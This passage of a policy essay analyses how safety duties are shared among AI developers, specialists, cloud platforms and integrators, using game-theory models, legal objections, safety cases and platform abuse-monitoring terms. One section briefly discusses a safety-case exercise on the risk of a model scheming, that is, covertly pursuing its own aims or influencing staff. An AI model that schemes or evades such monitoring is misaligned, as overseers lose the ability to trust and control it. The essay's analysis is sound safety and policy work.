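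The proof assumes that the two sides bargain over the fee and how much safety work the downstream firm will do, and that each knows what it is getting. A hospital that clicks "I Accept" doesn't bargain over either term. It probably can't tell how carefully its supplier monitors for misuse, and if the monitoring would protect a hundred hospitals, each has a reason to free-ride. If nobody can sue over a harm, a clause that shifts losses between firms gives none of them a reason to prevent it.

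### A game between a developer and a specialist

In a chain, one firm's effort changes how much another needs to do, but the calculation so far treats each firm as if it acted alone. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this interaction as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a "domain specialist" that adapts the model for a particular field. In the hospital's chain, the specialist would be the integrator.

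The game runs in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model up to a safety level β₀.
4. The specialist raises the safety of the finished product to β₁.
5. The product earns revenue, and the firms split it as agreed.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, where safety is the only quality that matters, their earnings are:

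- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Costs are quadratic, so each further increase in safety costs more than the last. Customers pay for safety in this game, and the model leaves out harm to third parties, so firms that provide too little safety are falling short by their own standards.

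The specialist moves last, so solving the game starts with its decision. Without a floor, it adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. It therefore adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁, however much the developer has built. The developer can foresee this and builds δr/2c₀.

Suppose r is 4, both cost parameters are 1, and the split is fixed at half each. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

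| Floor | Developer builds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 on the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 on the specialist | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1.2 on the developer | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.40 |
| 1.2 on the developer, 2.5 on the specialist | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.56 | 3.31 |

With no floor, the developer builds 1 and the specialist adds another 1. The product earns 8, so each firm receives 4, spends 1 and keeps 3.

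A floor of 1.8 on the specialist lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.8, because it makes the developer better off leaving all the work to the specialist. Without the floor, a developer that built nothing would end up with a product at safety 1 and earn only 2. With the floor, the specialist has to bring the product up to 1.8 whatever it receives. Doing all of this alone costs the specialist 3.24 out of revenue of 3.60, which is still better than walking away. The developer spends nothing and keeps its whole 3.60.

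Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In the example, any floor on the specialist between 1.5 and 2 backfires, and one just above 1.5 reduces safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 1.5 doesn't backfire, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just under the unregulated level backfires whenever each firm gets some of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the developer's share is small. If the developer received only a quarter of the revenue in this example, a floor would have to exceed 1.75 to reduce safety.

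For a floor to backfire, the developer must also have some safety effort to withdraw. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither firm would work on it without a rule, so no floor could make matters worse. A floor can therefore backfire only where the commercial view is at least partly right.

In the paper's example, r is 1 and the firms know the floor when they bargain over how to split the revenue. A floor of 0.49 on the specialist lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49, but it raises the developer's share of the revenue from 50% to about 88% and leaves the specialist with no profit. On these numbers, I would worry more about the specialist's survival than about the small loss of safety, and so might a regulator that wanted small firms to stay in the market.

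Strong safety floors work better. With a floor of 2.5 on the specialist alone, the developer has to build 0.26, because with any less the specialist would lose money and quit. Safety rises to 2.5, but the specialist makes no profit, and a real firm in that position would probably move to other business.

With floors of 1.2 on the developer and 2.5 on the specialist, safety reaches 2.5 and both firms earn more than they did with no rule. They need a regulator for this because, once the developer has built 1.2, the specialist would earn 3.40 by stopping at 2.2 and only 3.31 by going on to 2.5. The developer can foresee this, so it has little reason to believe a promise from the specialist to reach 2.5. A legal floor makes the promise credible, and economists call this a commitment device. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, there is always a pair of floors slightly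 above the unregulated levels that leaves both firms better off, and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The two firms' joint earnings are highest at a safety level of 4, where each firm builds 2 and earns 4. Each instead builds only 1, because it pays the full cost of its own effort but receives half of the resulting revenue. This is free-riding within a single supply chain, and it happens even though customers are willing to pay for safety.

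A fuller version of the game lets the firms spend on performance as well as safety. Across 49,686 computer-solved cases with different floors and revenue splits, backfiring again appeared where the specialist's floor was just below the unregulated level and the developer's was much lower. Both firms tended to gain when their floors were roughly equal. In a further set of cases where only the specialist had a floor, the developer spent only on performance and left safety to the specialist.

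In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer puts this more plainly, comparing such a rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. His AI example is a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes, which can run clinical tests and check for errors but can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. The game's formulas omit this difficulty because a unit of safety counts the same in them whoever builds it. If the specialist cannot replace what the developer leaves out, a badly placed rule could do more damage than it does in the game. Laufer also says that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law.

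### A developer and several competing firms

Tsoy reaches a more reassuring conclusion about weak rules. In his model, one developer supplies several firms that compete for the same customers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty. The developer bears neither directly, and cares about safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

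The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then bargains with the developer over the fee, and then decides how much safety work of its own to add. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce.

Safety work here means collecting examples and training the model on them. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the developer's safety data, k is the firm's own, and b measures the accident costs that more data can reduce. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general-purpose data is less useful to a firm, such as a travel agency, than the firm's own data. β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates.

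Each firm has a target for total safety, which depends on its market and costs but not on what the developer did. The firm adds whatever safety is still needed to reach that target, and adds nothing if the developer has already passed it.

The developer may spend too little on safety because it negotiates its fee after paying for the safety work. The firms then have no reason to reimburse that spending. They bargain only over how to divide the benefit of using the model, and the developer gets just part of it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If the developer charges flat fees and captures half of the benefit, and ρ is one half, it collects roughly a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the whole industry's profit while the firms are still adding their own data (my calculation from Tsoy's formula). Fees per token, the small unit of text by which developers often charge, weaken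 the developer's incentive a little further.

If the developer spends too little on safety, customers still get the same level of safety as long as the firms top the product up to their target. The loss is financial, because every firm pays separately for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. Customers get a less safe product only if adequate spending by the developer would have taken the product past that target on its own.

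Downstream, the problem is almost the reverse, because competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, but some of those extra sales come from its rivals and add nothing to the industry's total. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, each firm's target under Tsoy's formulas is about 53% above the level that would maximise industry profit.

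This is probably the best theoretical support for the view that competition can produce safety, but maximum industry profit is a low standard. Tsoy also calculates the level that is best when consumers' gains from the products are included, and the firms in the same five-firm example fall about 3% short of it. Even that standard leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Adding competitors doesn't help either, because each firm then sells less and has less to gain from cutting its costs, which lowers the target.

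In this theoretical model, a minimum safety requirement for downstream firms never reduces total safety. A requirement below their target changes nothing, while a higher one makes them do more and the developer still does at least as much as before. A minimum requirement for the developer also raises total safety or leaves it unchanged. However, strict rules reduce profits and could lead firms to give up the AI model or push the developer out of the market.

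### Why only one of the models predicts backfiring

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's squared costs and its lack of any direct treatment of competition or bargaining. The second criticism is a bit harsh, since Laufer and colleagues do have the firms bargain, though over shares of revenue and before the developer builds anything.

The outcome depends heavily on when the firms agree on payment. In the earlier example, r was 4 and both cost parameters were 1. If the firms instead negotiate a flat fee after the developer has built the model, and split the gain equally, then with no rule the developer still builds in a safety level of 1, but the specialist now adds 2 because it keeps all of the extra revenue. Final safety is 3. A floor on the specialist set below 3 doesn't tempt the developer to do less, because any safety it leaves out raises the specialist's costs and so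 lowers the fee. Under a fixed revenue share, the developer could shift that work to the specialist without paying for it.

Whether a weak floor backfires also depends on how the specialist behaves. In the game where backfiring occurs, the specialist adds the same amount whatever it receives, so the product ends up worse when the developer does less. The weak floor then binds, and the specialist has to fill part of the gap. If the specialist instead always brought the product up to 2, as Tsoy's firms do with their target, a developer on a fixed share would build nothing even without a rule, so a floor of 1.8 could not reduce its effort.

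Either change alone prevents backfiring in this example. So the disagreement is about whether downstream firms make up for a weak model without being told to, and whether a developer earns less when it leaves them more work.

The evidence from real markets is mixed on both points. Prices can follow safety work fairly quickly, which is closer to Tsoy's model. AWS, for instance, may raise its fees on 30 days' notice, so a supplier that has made its service safer need not wait years to charge for it. But a firm can only make up for faults it knows about. The sepsis company in Hopkins and colleagues' hypothetical case never learned why hospitals were leaving it. A firm like that can't tell how much safety work it must add to reach a target, and its suppliers are unlikely to lose fees over a fault that nobody has traced to them. My guess is that weak downstream rules are more likely to backfire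 where faults are hard to trace, but neither paper tests its model against what firms actually spend.

Both models also assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce a floor perfectly. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, because his formula describes everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. This omission seriously weakens his result as reassurance about frontier models. Competition for customers doesn't change the fact that a firm can't lose more than it owns. If a firm is worth $1 billion and could cause $50 billion of harm, it would bear at most 2% of the loss even if the courts held it fully responsible.

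### Adding a firm that takes a commission

Both models have only two layers, a developer and the firms that build on its AI model, with no separate intermediary. An integrator therefore fits reasonably well, but a platform such as Bedrock does not. What follows is inference from the two models, not a result from either paper.

In the first example, the developer and specialist agreed a revenue split in advance and reached a safety level of 2 without any rule. If a platform takes 20% of the revenue before the other two divide the rest equally, each of them receives less for every unit of safety, so each builds 0.8 and final safety falls to 1.6. If the platform can also do safety work at the same cost as the others, it finds it worthwhile to add 0.4, which brings safety back to 2. The recovery is exact only because all three face the same costs. In general, though, an intermediary that takes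 a commission and does no safety work seems to make the product less safe, because it gives the others less reason to invest in safety.

A floor can still backfire when there is a platform. When a floor of 1.8 applies only to the specialist, the developer again builds nothing, and the platform builds about 0.1, just enough to stop the specialist from quitting.

Even this may overstate how much a platform would do for safety, because the game ties the platform's revenue to safety. A platform that takes a commission on usage earns the same from a harmful request as from a harmless one, and it loses money whenever it refuses service. In Tsoy's model, a commission on every token would act much like a higher running cost. Firms would use the AI less and so have less to gain from making it safer. A flat access fee would avoid this, as long as it did not drive firms away.

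A platform that carries several developers' models also has some protection, which the developers lack, when one of those models causes an accident. Customers who abandon the model may choose another on the same platform, which then still collects its commission. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it more to lose than a platform that only sells a developer's models, but Anthropic is just one of its suppliers.

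But the same position between the two sides could make a platform useful as a private regulator. It could require developers to meet one standard before it lists their models, and specialists to meet another before they sell products built on them. Suppose the platform in the example does no safety work itself but imposes the floors of 1.2 and 2.5. Safety rises from 1.6 to 2.5, the developer's earnings from 1.92 to 2.56, and the specialist's from 1.92 to 2.31. The platform's commission rises from 1.28 to 2.00, so it would have a good reason to impose the floors even without a law.

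That depends on customers being willing to pay for the extra safety, as they are in the game. It also depends on the specialist having no other platform to use, because it would still earn slightly more by falling short of its floor, and a rival with looser terms could let it do so. Some of the contractual power already exists. AWS may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk to a third party, but it may then lose the customer's fees.

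## The view that intermediaries should not hold this role

A platform could have strong incentives to do safety work and still be the wrong firm to do it. Critics argue that the work would expose customers' secrets, give a few large companies power over their rivals, encourage everyone else to be less careful, and fall to firms that don't understand what they are checking. These objections apply to different tasks, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

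### Confidential work

One objection is that the role threatens customers' privacy. Companies keep patient records, trade secrets and model training data in the cloud, and a provider often can't tell what a customer is doing without looking at some of this material. Once the provider has looked, the customer no longer controls who knows about it, and the information may reach the government. On this view, providers that have to judge their customers' work become a means of surveillance, even if their intentions are good.

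Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, tests this argument against US constitutional law. One of her main examples is a rule the Commerce Department drafted in January 2024, which would have required cloud companies to report the names, addresses and payment details of foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement a year later. The privacy problem arises because the draft did not specify how anyone would determine a model's capabilities.

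The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't stop a company from searching its customers' files unless the company does so mainly to help the government, in which case courts treat the company as a government agent. The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. Google chose to look, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held that this did not make it a government agent. Lu thinks providers would have been similarly safe under the draft rule because it covered only training runs they already knew about. If a law required providers to open customers' data, which they don't appear to do now, they would struggle to claim a business reason of their own for doing so.

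Many customers have also taken steps to keep the provider from seeing their data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, which processes data inside isolated hardware so that their own staff can't read it. Courts have not settled whether encrypting data in the cloud creates a constitutional right to privacy. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that it is closer to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Since then the Supreme Court has protected the contents of mobile phones and the location records they generate, which helps Lu's argument.

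The First Amendment matters because it limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The government can generally require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if doing so isn't too burdensome. Lu's conclusions vary with what a provider would have to hand over:

| Demand on the provider | As a search | As compelled speech |
|---|---|---|
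| Customer's name, address and payment details | Probably unprotected | Probably allowed |
| Amount and timing of computing used | Probably unprotected | Probably allowed |
| A judgement on whether a model could help attackers | Depends on whether the provider must open customers' data | May face a stricter test |
| Encrypted data, or software to decrypt it | Probably protected | A general back door would probably be struck down |

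The last argument, about compelled speech, is the weakest. Lu argues that code can express ideas, and that writing a back door would force a company to contradict its privacy promises. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts resolved the question. Several scholars think code that only performs a function isn't speech.

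Supporters of monitoring reply that providers can do useful work without seeing any of this content. For instance, the basic customer records that Heim and colleagues want providers to keep don't include it. Lu, citing another article by Heim and two co-authors, recommends limits on what a government may request and which companies it may ask. She also points to chips that could report how much work they did, and where, without revealing the work itself.

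This reply deals with most of the constitutional problem, but Lu admits that the less information regulators receive, the less they can learn from the scheme. They can detect a very large training run from the amount of computing used, but they can't tell from it whether a hospital chatbot gives bad advice about stitches, because good and bad advice take about the same amount of computing.

The reply also does not fully address voluntary monitoring. If a platform reads prompts for its own commercial reasons and passes on what it finds, the government can often use the material without a warrant, because a private company did the searching. Some appeals courts require a warrant if software flagged the material and no employee looked at it. Where those courts have jurisdiction, a platform that wants its reports to be immediately useful has an incentive to have staff read more of its customers'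 work.

The privacy argument therefore defeats any requirement that intermediaries inspect content, and so also any duty to verify what a customer's model is for when only the customer holds the encryption keys. Voluntary inspection is still legal in many cases, though customers have good reason to demand clear notice of it. The argument has little force against identity checks, basic record-keeping, or refusing service based on either. It also has little force against securing the system, which protects privacy. An integrator that configures a hospital's safeguards has the hospital's permission to see the data it needs.

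### Power over competitors

One objection is that refusing service can ruin an AI company, and the largest cloud providers have conflicts of interest in deciding whom to refuse. Most of the premises for this objection appear in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali, 2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, had 66% of the world market for cloud infrastructure and platforms at the end of 2024, close to the 63% of US passenger traffic that the three largest airlines carry. The cloud companies also compete with customers by selling their own models and applications, invest in some of them, and can see much of what the others are doing.

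Critics add that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an intermediary had made a safety decision honestly or for commercial gain. Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission report in which one of the big three cloud providers gave a large AI partner priority over a start-up for scarce chips. Companies have also long complained that AWS copies products that its customers build on its service. A firm that behaves this way might also falsely claim that a rival's model is dangerous. The rival could move to another cloud, but it would have to rewrite software, retrain staff and often pay to take its data out.

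The usual reply is that cloud companies already have this power. AWS's acceptable use policy forbids customers to promote "serious harm" and lets AWS investigate suspected breaches, and its contract allows immediate suspension on security grounds. Platforms also choose which models to list. According to Ramzanali, in August 2025 the big platforms had built in the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only where the platform's owner had a financial stake in the developer. The exact pattern has since changed, and Microsoft's platform now carries Claude. But no safety law required these choices, and the platforms would keep that discretion if the safety role were abolished.

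This is hard to dispute as a description of the present, but it is less convincing as a defence of giving the companies more to do. A legal duty could make a self-interested refusal look respectable and perhaps protect the company from being sued over it. The reply works only if the new task comes with rules that the company doesn't write itself and a way for customers to challenge its decisions.

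Ramzanali proposes rules of roughly this kind. Cloud companies would have to treat similar customers alike in access, price and quality, and publish their policies on denying service. They would also have to run know-your-customer checks, so he still gives them a safety role despite his evidence that they have too much power. He would go further and separate cloud infrastructure and platforms from AI models and applications, so that AWS, for instance, could no longer belong to a company that sells its own models. That would remove a cloud company's incentive to exclude competitors of its parent company's models, though a separate cloud company would still hesitate to cut off its biggest customer.

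Equal treatment could interfere with safety. Suppose a start-up is lawfully training a biology model, and a cloud company that sells a competing one thinks the work is too dangerous. Ramzanali's rule protects customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", so the dispute would depend on what counts as reasonable. The rule gives the start-up little protection if the cloud company decides that, but if a regulator does, the cloud company may have to serve a customer it sincerely considers dangerous while it waits for a decision.

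The argument from private power is therefore strongest against enforcement at the provider's discretion, including removing models from a catalogue. It is much weaker against cutting off a customer under a public rule, such as a sanctions list. It doesn't rule out record-keeping if the company can't use the records to copy its customers. Incident reports could go to an authority or to the developer concerned, so that a competitor doesn't collect reports of everyone's failures. The objection mostly doesn't apply to small integrators, since a client that one of them turns away can usually hire another.

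### When everyone expects someone else to check

An extra check by a cloud platform doesn't always make an AI system safer. A developer may test less if it thinks the platform will catch misuse, and a hospital that sees a well-known cloud company's name on a chatbot may assume that somebody has examined it. Neither can easily see how thorough the platform's check is.

In a hypothetical example, firms must become much less careful before extra checks do harm. One careful firm that catches 90% of faults lets 10% through. Three firms whose mistakes are independent would each need to catch about 54% to match it. If each catches only 50%, together they let 12.5% through. But firms that rely on the same test results will tend to miss the same faults, so a smaller drop in care could do harm.

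The evidence that firms would relax this much is mostly theoretical, and the models by Laufer and colleagues and by Tsoy give different results on whether a developer would cut back. A sensible response is to state exactly what each firm has checked, so that the next firm knows what is left to check.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers first supply a safety case for the model alone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An integrator would then build on the developer's case when arguing that the finished product is safe.

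This conclusion came from a twelve-week exercise in which a small team played the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The team examined the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, because Google DeepMind had already published a safety case on it. DeepMind argued that the model wasn't capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming.

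The published case was of little use to RobotCorp. It covered deployment inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which is not supplied with the model. It addressed only severe harm, which reviewers took to mean harm above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted losses kept below $10 million. Google DeepMind's researchers and outside reviewers had also found objections that nobody had resolved. The team designed its own controls instead, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

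Barrett and colleagues note that suppliers of parts for cars, railways and industrial machinery routinely state the conditions under which a part is safe. They want AI developers to do the same, and also to describe how the model fails and provide test results that an integrator can use in its own analysis. For the hospital's chatbot, a developer might say it had tested wound advice only in English and only for adults. The integrator would then have to route other patients to a nurse or run more tests. A new version of the model might need new evidence, as it would have at RobotCorp.

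RobotCorp is fictional, and the exercise drew on a single developer's safety case, so it can't show how often such evidence would work in practice. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that developers can keep arguing that their most capable models are unable to cause harm. The alternative is to show that a model is aligned, meaning it wouldn't try to cause harm in any deployment, but they know of no safety case that does so. Developers may therefore struggle to supply the evidence integrators need most.

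Another view is that the main responsibility belongs where the system is used. Its supporters argue that many accidents come from the way parts interact, even when each part works as designed, and that those interactions don't fully exist until a system is running. A model that summarises notes accurately can still contribute to a death if a tired doctor stops reading the originals. In 2011, US bank supervisors similarly told banks to have competent, independent people challenge the models they use, including those bought from vendors. The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because the user is the one seeking help to make a weapon, for example, so the safeguards have to come from elsewhere.

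The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. Barrett and colleagues also treat safety as a property of the whole system, and the conditions attached to a model tell its users what they must check themselves. The team also suggests that anyone who relies on another person's analysis should write down why that trust is justified, what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A hospital manager who had to do this might discover that the assurance "the platform checks for misuse" doesn't cover wrong medical advice. The team wrote tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't try them out.

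The risk of diluting responsibility is a good reason not to give an intermediary a broad duty to "make sure the system is safe", because everyone else could use that duty as an excuse to do less. This objection doesn't rule out specific tasks that nobody else is doing. It makes passing on safety information more important, since a developer's conditions are useless if a reseller or platform doesn't pass them on to the hospital using the system. A platform could also refuse to list a model that came without safety evidence, provided it didn't present the listing as proof of safety.

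### Knowing neither the model nor the clinic

A cloud provider can run a model for years without learning why it makes mistakes, and can serve a hospital without learning when a nurse should step in. Critics conclude that it would make poor safety judgements, blocking useful work that looks alarming and allowing harmful work that looks ordinary. Intermediaries in other industries have often blocked too much.

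Cloud providers usually look after the infrastructure while customers look after their own applications and data, which supports the first part of this argument. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the details of models that customers train on their machines. Providers do monitor how customers use the machines, mainly to manage performance and security, but technical limits restrict what closer monitoring could tell them.

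The RobotCorp example suggests that the work takes a lot of local knowledge. After weeks on one product, the team compared its safety case with British guidance on employees who turn against their employer, and realised it hadn't considered whether the agent might influence staff or open the company's systems to an outsider. The team had backgrounds in safety engineering and autonomous vehicles, and was working on a single company. A platform's safety team would have to cover hospitals, banks and car factories with far less time for each.

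The best answer to this objection is that many safety tasks don't need such knowledge. A provider can spot a stolen account without understanding medicine, and protect a model's files without knowing how the model reasons. Because it serves many customers at once, it may also notice problems that better-informed firms miss. If forty hospitals report trouble on the day a new model version arrives, the provider has good reason to warn its other customers before anyone knows the cause. The objection is also overstated for companies that develop models themselves. Google knows a great deal about Gemini, though not necessarily about a rival's model running on its machines.

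The objection rules out any task that requires a provider to decide whether a model is fit for a particular use. That includes setting a clinic's safeguards, apart from cautious defaults that the clinic can adjust, and refusing service because an application seems badly designed. Providers could still secure systems, keep records, check identities, relay warnings and enforce rules when a breach is plain from the account itself, such as payment with a stolen card.

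A cloud provider could learn more by reading more of its customers' work, but that would raise the privacy objection again and, where it competes with those customers, the objection about power. An integrator is in a better position because it has usually studied the client's work with permission and can ask staff, such as a hospital's nurses, what goes wrong. It mainly lacks knowledge of the model, which evidence from the developer would supply. A small software firm may still be unable to turn that evidence into a sound safety case, given how much trouble the RobotCorp team had with one product and one kind of risk.

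## What cloud providers and integrators can see and stop

A firm's ability to act on a risk depends mostly on what it sells. Suppose a thief steals the key to a hospital's AI account and uses it to write malicious software. The company that rents out the chips would see only that the chips were busy. The platform running the model could read the requests, if its terms with the hospital allowed that. A reseller would see a bigger bill, and the integrator that built the hospital's chatbot might notice charges for requests its software never sent.

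| Service | Identity and payment | Volume of use | Prompts and outputs | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Of the account holder | Yes | Not without opening the customer's data | No |
| Model-serving platform | Of the account holder | Yes | Yes if it runs the model, within its terms | Only what the traffic suggests |
| Reseller's account | The reseller knows the buyer; the platform may know only the reseller | The reseller sees each buyer's; the platform may see only the total | Whoever runs the model, and the reseller if requests pass through its software | Rarely |
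| Integrator's project | Of the client, and often of the client's users | While it manages the system | In testing, and later if the client agrees | Yes |

### Rented chips

Heim and colleagues think a compute provider's billing and hardware data are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a frontier model, and to measure how much computing a job has used. But without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider currently can't verify what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing might one day let customers prove this without revealing anything else, but that needs more research.

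A compute provider is much better placed to check on developers than on users, because when a platform rents chips to serve a model, the chips' owner sees the requests of all the platform's customers as one customer's workload. A thief's requests would be mixed in with everyone else's.

A cloud provider can do a lot to restrict the customers it can see. Heim and colleagues give the examples of refusing to run a model that lacks a required licence and disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. But switching off a platform's chips would also cut off its legitimate users, such as hospitals, so this power suits an emergency or a clear breach by a developer. Heim and colleagues also say that reliably classifying workloads is an unsolved problem when a customer is trying to disguise them.

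Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company develops AI on its own chips. Such a company can see everything it needs to, but it would be checking itself.

### A model-serving platform

A platform that runs a model handles every prompt and answer, so its terms largely determine what it looks at. AWS changed its terms in 2026. In early June, AWS described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, and said that it neither stored prompts nor let anyone read them. By October, AWS was storing all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff could review whatever its classifiers flagged. (A classifier is software that sorts content into categories, such as harmful and harmless.)

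The terms also vary by model. Google's are the most elaborate. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets different rules for most of Google's own models, its most sensitive ones, and powerful models from other developers. Microsoft has one set of rules for the models it sells itself, including OpenAI's, while Anthropic's rules apply to Claude.

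| Model and platform | What the firm stores to detect abuse | Who may examine it | Does the developer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's software; AWS staff if flagged | No |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's software | No |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | Samples from suspicious use, for human review | Microsoft's software, then its staff if necessary | No |
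| Claude Fable on Foundry | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic's software; approved Anthropic staff if flagged | Yes, Anthropic runs the service |
| Claude Fable on Google's platform | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google's and Anthropic's software; Google staff if flagged | Customers must agree to share it for Fable 5 |
| Most Gemini models on Google's platform | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google's software; Google staff if flagged | Google is the developer |
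| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google's platform | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days, in the customer's environment | Google's software; Google staff for some customers | Google is the developer |

The table gives no period for OpenAI's models on Foundry, but Singh (2025) told a customer on Microsoft's behalf that it was up to 30 days (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

Large customers can often avoid human review of their prompts. Google exempts those with a negotiated master agreement when they use Google's own models. Microsoft will stop storing prompts for human review if it approves a customer's request, but it accepts requests only from customers that have an account team or belong to an eligible programme. Microsoft's software may still check these customers' prompts as they arrive.

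There is a reasonable case for these exemptions, since an established bank is less likely to be a front for criminals than a new customer is. But a bank's account is also worth stealing, and a thief who used it would have the bank's exemption until somebody noticed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers.

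A platform can respond more precisely than a compute provider. Microsoft filters prompts and answers as they pass through, and can slow or suspend an account. AWS may block a request that appears to contain images of child sexual abuse and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the US. For other suspected breaches, AWS asks the account holder by email for an explanation, and may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or doesn't answer. In 2025, Microsoft typically gave customers a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or repeated cases.

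Even with all this, the platform often can't tell what a request is for. It can read a request to find flaws in a piece of software, for instance, but often can't tell whether the sender owns the software or wants to break into it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days as a condition of using the model. The rule applies on every platform to covered models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as those whose capabilities are a substantial step up and raise the risk from misuse. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the covered models in November.

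Most customers noticed no change from the rule. It affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only when software compares many requests. For example, a request to sort a folder of emails looks like office work unless the same account has just sorted the emails of forty unrelated companies.

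By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that the software flags, and each time they do, the access goes into a log they can't alter.

On 12 June, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers", but gave no figure. The acknowledgement appeared in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which concerned an order that took the model off the market. Microsoft was one of the reluctant customers. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft had removed Fable 5 from the models its own staff could choose in Copilot, because storage conflicted with the company's zero-retention standard. Microsoft continued to offer the model to its customers.

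In September, after talking to more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and sends what it flags to the customer's staff. Many customers had said their own staff had to do the reviewing, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic doesn't charge for the scheme, but the cloud provider earns a little by billing the customer for storage.

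Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as Anthropic backing away under pressure from customers, and noted that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. That description is a bit harsh on the finished scheme, which still stores data and compares requests over time, but it is fairer to the transition. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention (on Bedrock, until 31 December 2026). Software still checks their requests as they arrive, but Anthropic had argued that checking each interaction and then discarding it was not enough.

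Alerting the customer should work well when the customer is the victim, such as the hospital with the stolen key. It would work badly if the customer's own managers were behind the misuse, which may be one reason Anthropic decides who is eligible.

### The price of a false alarm

Storing traffic is only useful if someone handles the alerts, which gets expensive. A simple example with illustrative numbers shows why.

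If a platform has one million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the accounts it flags are malicious, even though the detector sounds accurate.

Suppose it costs $20 for a person to review an account. Reviewing all 10,089 costs about $202,000, or $2,240 for each malicious account found. If each malicious account would otherwise have caused $10,000 of harm, the reviews prevent $900,000 of harm and are worthwhile for society. But if the platform would have borne only 10% of that harm, it saves $90,000 and ends up $112,000 worse off.

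The platform could avoid paying for reviews by suspending every flagged account, but that would cut off 9,999 honest customers. If one in ten of them left for good, and each would have brought in $500 of profit, the platform would lose about $500,000.

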